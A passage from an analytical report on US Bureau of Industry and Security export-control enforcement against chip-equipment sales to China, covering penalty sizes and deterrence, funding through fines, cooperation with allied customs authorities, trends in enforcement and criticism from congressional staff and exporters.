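At a 30 percent margin, Applied would have earned about $38 million on the shipments, and a 15 percent chance of paying the maximum penalty of $252 million would have wiped out that gain on average. The threat deters companies only if BIS regularly seeks the maximum. A company that expected to settle for a tenth of it would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

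The other civil settlements in the first half of 2026 with companies selling to SMIC or Huawei were much smaller. Bosch paid $36 million, and Exyte, Solventum and Coastal PVA Technology paid about $1.5 million each. Applied accounts for 86 percent of these five penalties, so the 2026 total depends on one company almost as heavily as the 2025 total did.

A few very large cases can still change behavior. The subcommittee's staff compare export controls with the American law against foreign bribery. The largest US penalty under that law before 2008 was $44 million. Siemens then paid American authorities $800 million, and many companies built serious compliance programs in response. Fisher-Owens, a lawyer interviewed by Kharon, similarly sees the Applied penalty as a sign that BIS thinks big companies ignore small fines.

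Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The enforcement unit would cost $179 million more in 2027. The Applied penalty alone would cover that increase, but all the penalties from 2024 would have covered less than a tenth of it. An agency that had to fund itself through fines would also have a reason to pursue rich companies that made legal mistakes over smugglers who have little money but may be doing more harm.

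### Help from partner governments

BIS agents have no police powers abroad, so the bureau depends on foreign police and customs officers for much of the work its agents would do themselves in the United States. Singaporean police joined BIS's visit to Megaspeed, for example. The Common High Priority List also gives European, British and Japanese customs officers the same products to watch for.

Cooperation is much more useful where the partner country's own law forbids the shipment. Its customs officers can then stop the goods and its prosecutors can bring a case without enforcing American rules. Where the laws differ, a foreign company may break American law without realizing it. BIS fined Germany's Exyte $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had supplied SMIC with goods obtained from distributors in China. A German export control would not obviously cover goods moving between companies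 inside China, and BIS found that the subsidiary had not understood that American law did.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to narrow these gaps through trade policy. According to its annual report, several countries have signed trade agreements that require them to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement. The report doesn't name the countries or describe any resulting seizure or prosecution, so it is too early to judge whether the agreements will have any effect. BIS also admits to a "lack of alignment" with allies on chipmaking equipment and components, which is a serious gap because a Chinese factory that can't buy an American machine may be able to buy a similar one elsewhere.

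### Is enforcement stronger?

BIS says its enforcement was "far stronger" in 2025 than in 2024. The best evidence is the rise in indictments from 112 to 162, because one large case can distort a sum of money more than a count of indictments. The number of checks also rose, and BIS began to use the "reason to know" standard against a major company.

The previous administration deserves some of the credit, because export cases usually take four or five years and many of those that ended in 2025 probably began under President Biden. In January 2024 Axelrod, then head of enforcement, said that BIS was on the "cusp" of announcing larger penalties, but eleven months later the subcommittee's staff noted that BIS had announced none. Kessler's description of the earlier penalties as "anemic" is fair, and Democratic Senate staff had made much the same complaint about the Biden administration.

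Everyday enforcement does not appear to have surged along with fines. In fiscal 2025, BIS issued 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232, about 1,400 actions in total. GAO counted 1,846 actions for 2023, but its figure also includes cases that led to charges. Adding 2025's indictments and civil cases brings that year's total to only about 1,600. The categories may not match exactly.

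The subcommittee's staff also argued that BIS relied too much on companies' goodwill. From fiscal 2022 to May 2024, BIS reviewed the compliance programs of only four semiconductor-related companies, all at the companies' own request. The staff wanted BIS to make such programs compulsory and to require regular outside reviews, as American law already does for money-transfer businesses. BIS preferred voluntary cooperation because it can ask companies for something new without first writing a regulation, which helps when smuggling routes change every few months. But this reliance on cooperation also made officials worry that the subcommittee's requests for records would discourage companies from cooperating.

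Exporters have a different complaint. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* objects that BIS's plans for 2027 do nothing for licensing, outreach and guidance. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the request includes 38 engineers who would help with licensing decisions as well as testify in court. But companies do need more guidance. BIS answered more than 35,500 phone and email questions in fiscal 2025, 15 percent more than the year before, and the Exyte and Coastal PVA cases both involved companies that didn't know the rules applied to them. For such companies, a clear answer before the sale would have prevented the violation at far less cost than a penalty several years later.
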